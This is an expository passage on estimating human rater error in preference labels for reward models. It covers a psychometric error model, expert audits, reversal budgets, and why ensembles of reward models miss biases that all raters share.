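To set a budget from evidence, a developer needs to know where the errors come from. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a method from psychological testing. They model the tendency of rater $i$ to label item $j$ correctly on occasion $t$ as

$$Y^*_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ the rater's lasting habits and $\sigma_{ijt}$ passing influences such as tiredness. A link function converts the total into a probability. For subjective tasks, an extra term represents each rater's stable reading of each item, so that disagreement doesn't automatically count as error.

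Different data separate different terms:

| What the developer collects | What it helps to separate | What it informs |
|---|---|---|
| The same rater's label on the same item, weeks later | Passing noise from stable judgments | Flip rate |
| Labels from several raters on the same set of items | Raters' habits from hard items | Contaminated fraction |
| Expert labels, or items with known answers | Shared mistakes from the truth | Explicit correction |

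Chew and colleagues tested the model on 500 items where four people judged whether one sentence follows from another, so the error rates below are not estimates for preference data. Two months later, the same people reviewed the pooled labels and explanations. Measured against the consensus, a typical label had an 18% chance of being wrong. That chance rose to 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, 23% for a rater one standard deviation more error-prone, and 22% for an occasion one standard deviation less favourable.

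When labels were judged against each rater's own later verdict, differences between items almost disappeared, but the error rate rose from 7% to 21% with a more error-prone rater. Chew and colleagues conclude that stable personal differences explain much of the disagreement, though the size of those differences is uncertain because the study had only four raters.

The method can't detect a mistake that all raters make. In the formula, $\mu_j$ and $\beta_j$ depend only on the item, so the labels can identify only their sum. If all raters overrate length, the bias looks like a property of every pair with a long answer. Measuring errors against the consensus counts a shared mistake as correct. Chew and colleagues warn that raters may agree because they use the same shortcut, such as looking for words that appear in both sentences.

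### An audit that finds 160 errors

Suppose experts re-label a random sample of 1,000 comparisons, each with one right answer, and find 160 of the original labels wrong. The error rate is 16%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.16 \times 0.84/1000} = 1.2$ points and a margin of ±2.3 points. The estimate looks precise enough to set a budget, but the errors may be very unevenly spread.

| | Answers raters can check | Convincing wrong answers | All pairs |
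|---|---|---|---|
| Labels audited | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Labels wrong | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Error rate | 5% ± 1.5 | 60% ± 6.8 | 16% ± 2.3 |
| Recorded win rate of the right answer | 95% | 40% | 84% |
| Range under a 16% contamination budget | 94% to 100% | 29% to 48% | – |

On a fifth of the data, most raters chose the wrong answer. With a budget of 16% contamination for every pair, the range of possible win rates for the right answer lies entirely below 50% on these pairs, so the analyst would confidently conclude that the wrong answer is better. Raising the budget to 60% everywhere would make the range cover the truth on these pairs, but then any recorded win rate up to 80% would count as undecided, even on pairs that raters judge well.

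The developer needs a separate budget for each group of labels, so it has to decide before the audit which groups to compare. Good ways to group labels include response length, confident wording and whether raters had time to check the facts. If the developer instead splits 1,000 labels into 20 groups of 50 and picks out the group with the highest error rate, that rate will typically be about 26% by chance, even if the true rate is 16% in every group. A new sample from that group can show whether the difference is real. Rare groups also need extra labels, because a random audit of 1,000 labels includes only about 10 from a topic that makes up 1% of the data.

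### When the experts are wrong too

Expert errors can make an audit's figure too high or too low. Suppose the experts disagree with the raters on 16% of labels. If the experts make independent mistakes on 5% of labels, some of those disagreements are expert errors, and the raters' real error rate is $(0.16-0.05)/(1-2\times0.05) = 12\%$. If the experts instead make no independent mistakes but share the raters' mistake on another 10% of labels, they will approve those labels, and the audit's figure will still be 16% when the true rate is 26%.

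Experts and raters are likely to make the same mistakes when they have learned the task from the same instructions, see the same incomplete log or trust the same fluent prose. Adding more experts of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias these shared mistakes cause.

Experts are more useful if they have time or information that the raters lacked. Developers can also create pairs whose difference they know. For example, they might pad 200 answers without adding content. If raters choose the padded version over the original 60% of the time, the length bonus is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, with a margin of error of 0.28. Developers can subtract 0.41 from the gap between such answers and keep 0.28 as a budget for the remaining uncertainty. This test doesn't need an expert to judge the answers, but it measures only the biases that developers thought to test.

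### The smallest budget that reverses a conclusion

An analyst who has no good estimate of the error can instead report how large it would have to be to reverse a conclusion. If answer A wins a share $p' > \tfrac12$ of its recorded comparisons with B, that threshold depends on the type of budget.

| Recorded win rate of A | Shared bonus for A | Contaminated fraction | Error in the win rate | Allowance $\rho$ in DPO-PRO |
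|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 4% | 2 points | 0.002 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 20% | 10 points | 0.04 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 50% | 25 points | 0.33 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 80% | 40 points | 1.8 |

If A receives a share $p' > 1/2$ of the recorded votes against B, a bonus for A equal to the fitted reward gap, $\ln\big(p'/(1-p')\big)$, could account for its entire lead. False votes for A could also account for it if they made up a fraction $2p'-1$ of all votes and the rest split evenly. At either threshold the two answers could be tied, and a larger bonus or fraction of false votes could mean that B is ahead.

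Sampling error lowers these thresholds. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the lower end of the 95% interval is 50.4%, and contamination of about 1% is enough to put the result in doubt. At the same win rate, the threshold rises to 14% with 1,000 labels and 18% with 10,000. It cannot exceed 20% at this win rate, however many labels the developer collects.

A reversal budget lets readers apply their own estimate of rater error, but it can mislead them if they compare it with the wrong error rate. A threshold of 20% seems safe against an audited error rate of 16%, but not if the comparison belongs to the group where raters are wrong 60% of the time. The type of error also matters. Symmetric flips at any rate below one half cannot reverse a 60% majority, but a length bonus of 0.41 could produce that majority on its own.

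### Why several reward models can agree on a mistake

Some developers estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten on the same data with the same settings. Randomness in training still led the models to give noticeably different scores to the same answer about who created Superman.

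In later training, Banerjee and colleagues penalise a language model more heavily for moving away from its starting point on answers where the reward models' scores differ more. They trained GPT-2, a small older language model, 80 times with the usual penalty and 80 times with theirs. The share of runs that ended worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%, while the average reward did not change significantly.

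This reduces the risk from unstable reward models, but not the risk from biased labels. The method assumes that each estimated reward equals the true reward plus an error centred on zero. If raters share a bias $b$, the score from reward model $k$ is closer to

$$\hat r_k = r + b + e_k,$$

where $e_k$ is the variation between fits. Averaging more models shrinks the effect of $e_k$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. The spread between models does not include $b$ either, because it is the same in all of them. In the length example, ten models might estimate gaps around −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their average would have a 95% interval of about −0.36 to −0.24, although the true gap is 0.5.

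The experiment could not test for such a bias because it used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. Any bias that the larger model shared with the ten smaller ones would have counted as correct.

Agreement between the reward models can even strengthen the bias, because the more consistently they have learned the raters' mistake, the less the method limits its effect. If two answers have the same score variance $\sigma^2$, the ideal training result under this method multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by $e^{\text{gap}/(\beta\sigma^2)}$, where gap is the difference between their scores and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$ and a false lead of 0.3 for the long answer, its odds rise by a factor of 2.7 when the variance is 0.3, and by a factor of 20 when it is 0.1.

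Training each reward model on labels from a different group of raters would make the spread more informative. For example, if only some groups had the source documents, the models might give different scores to confident wrong answers. The spread would still not reveal mistakes that all the groups made.
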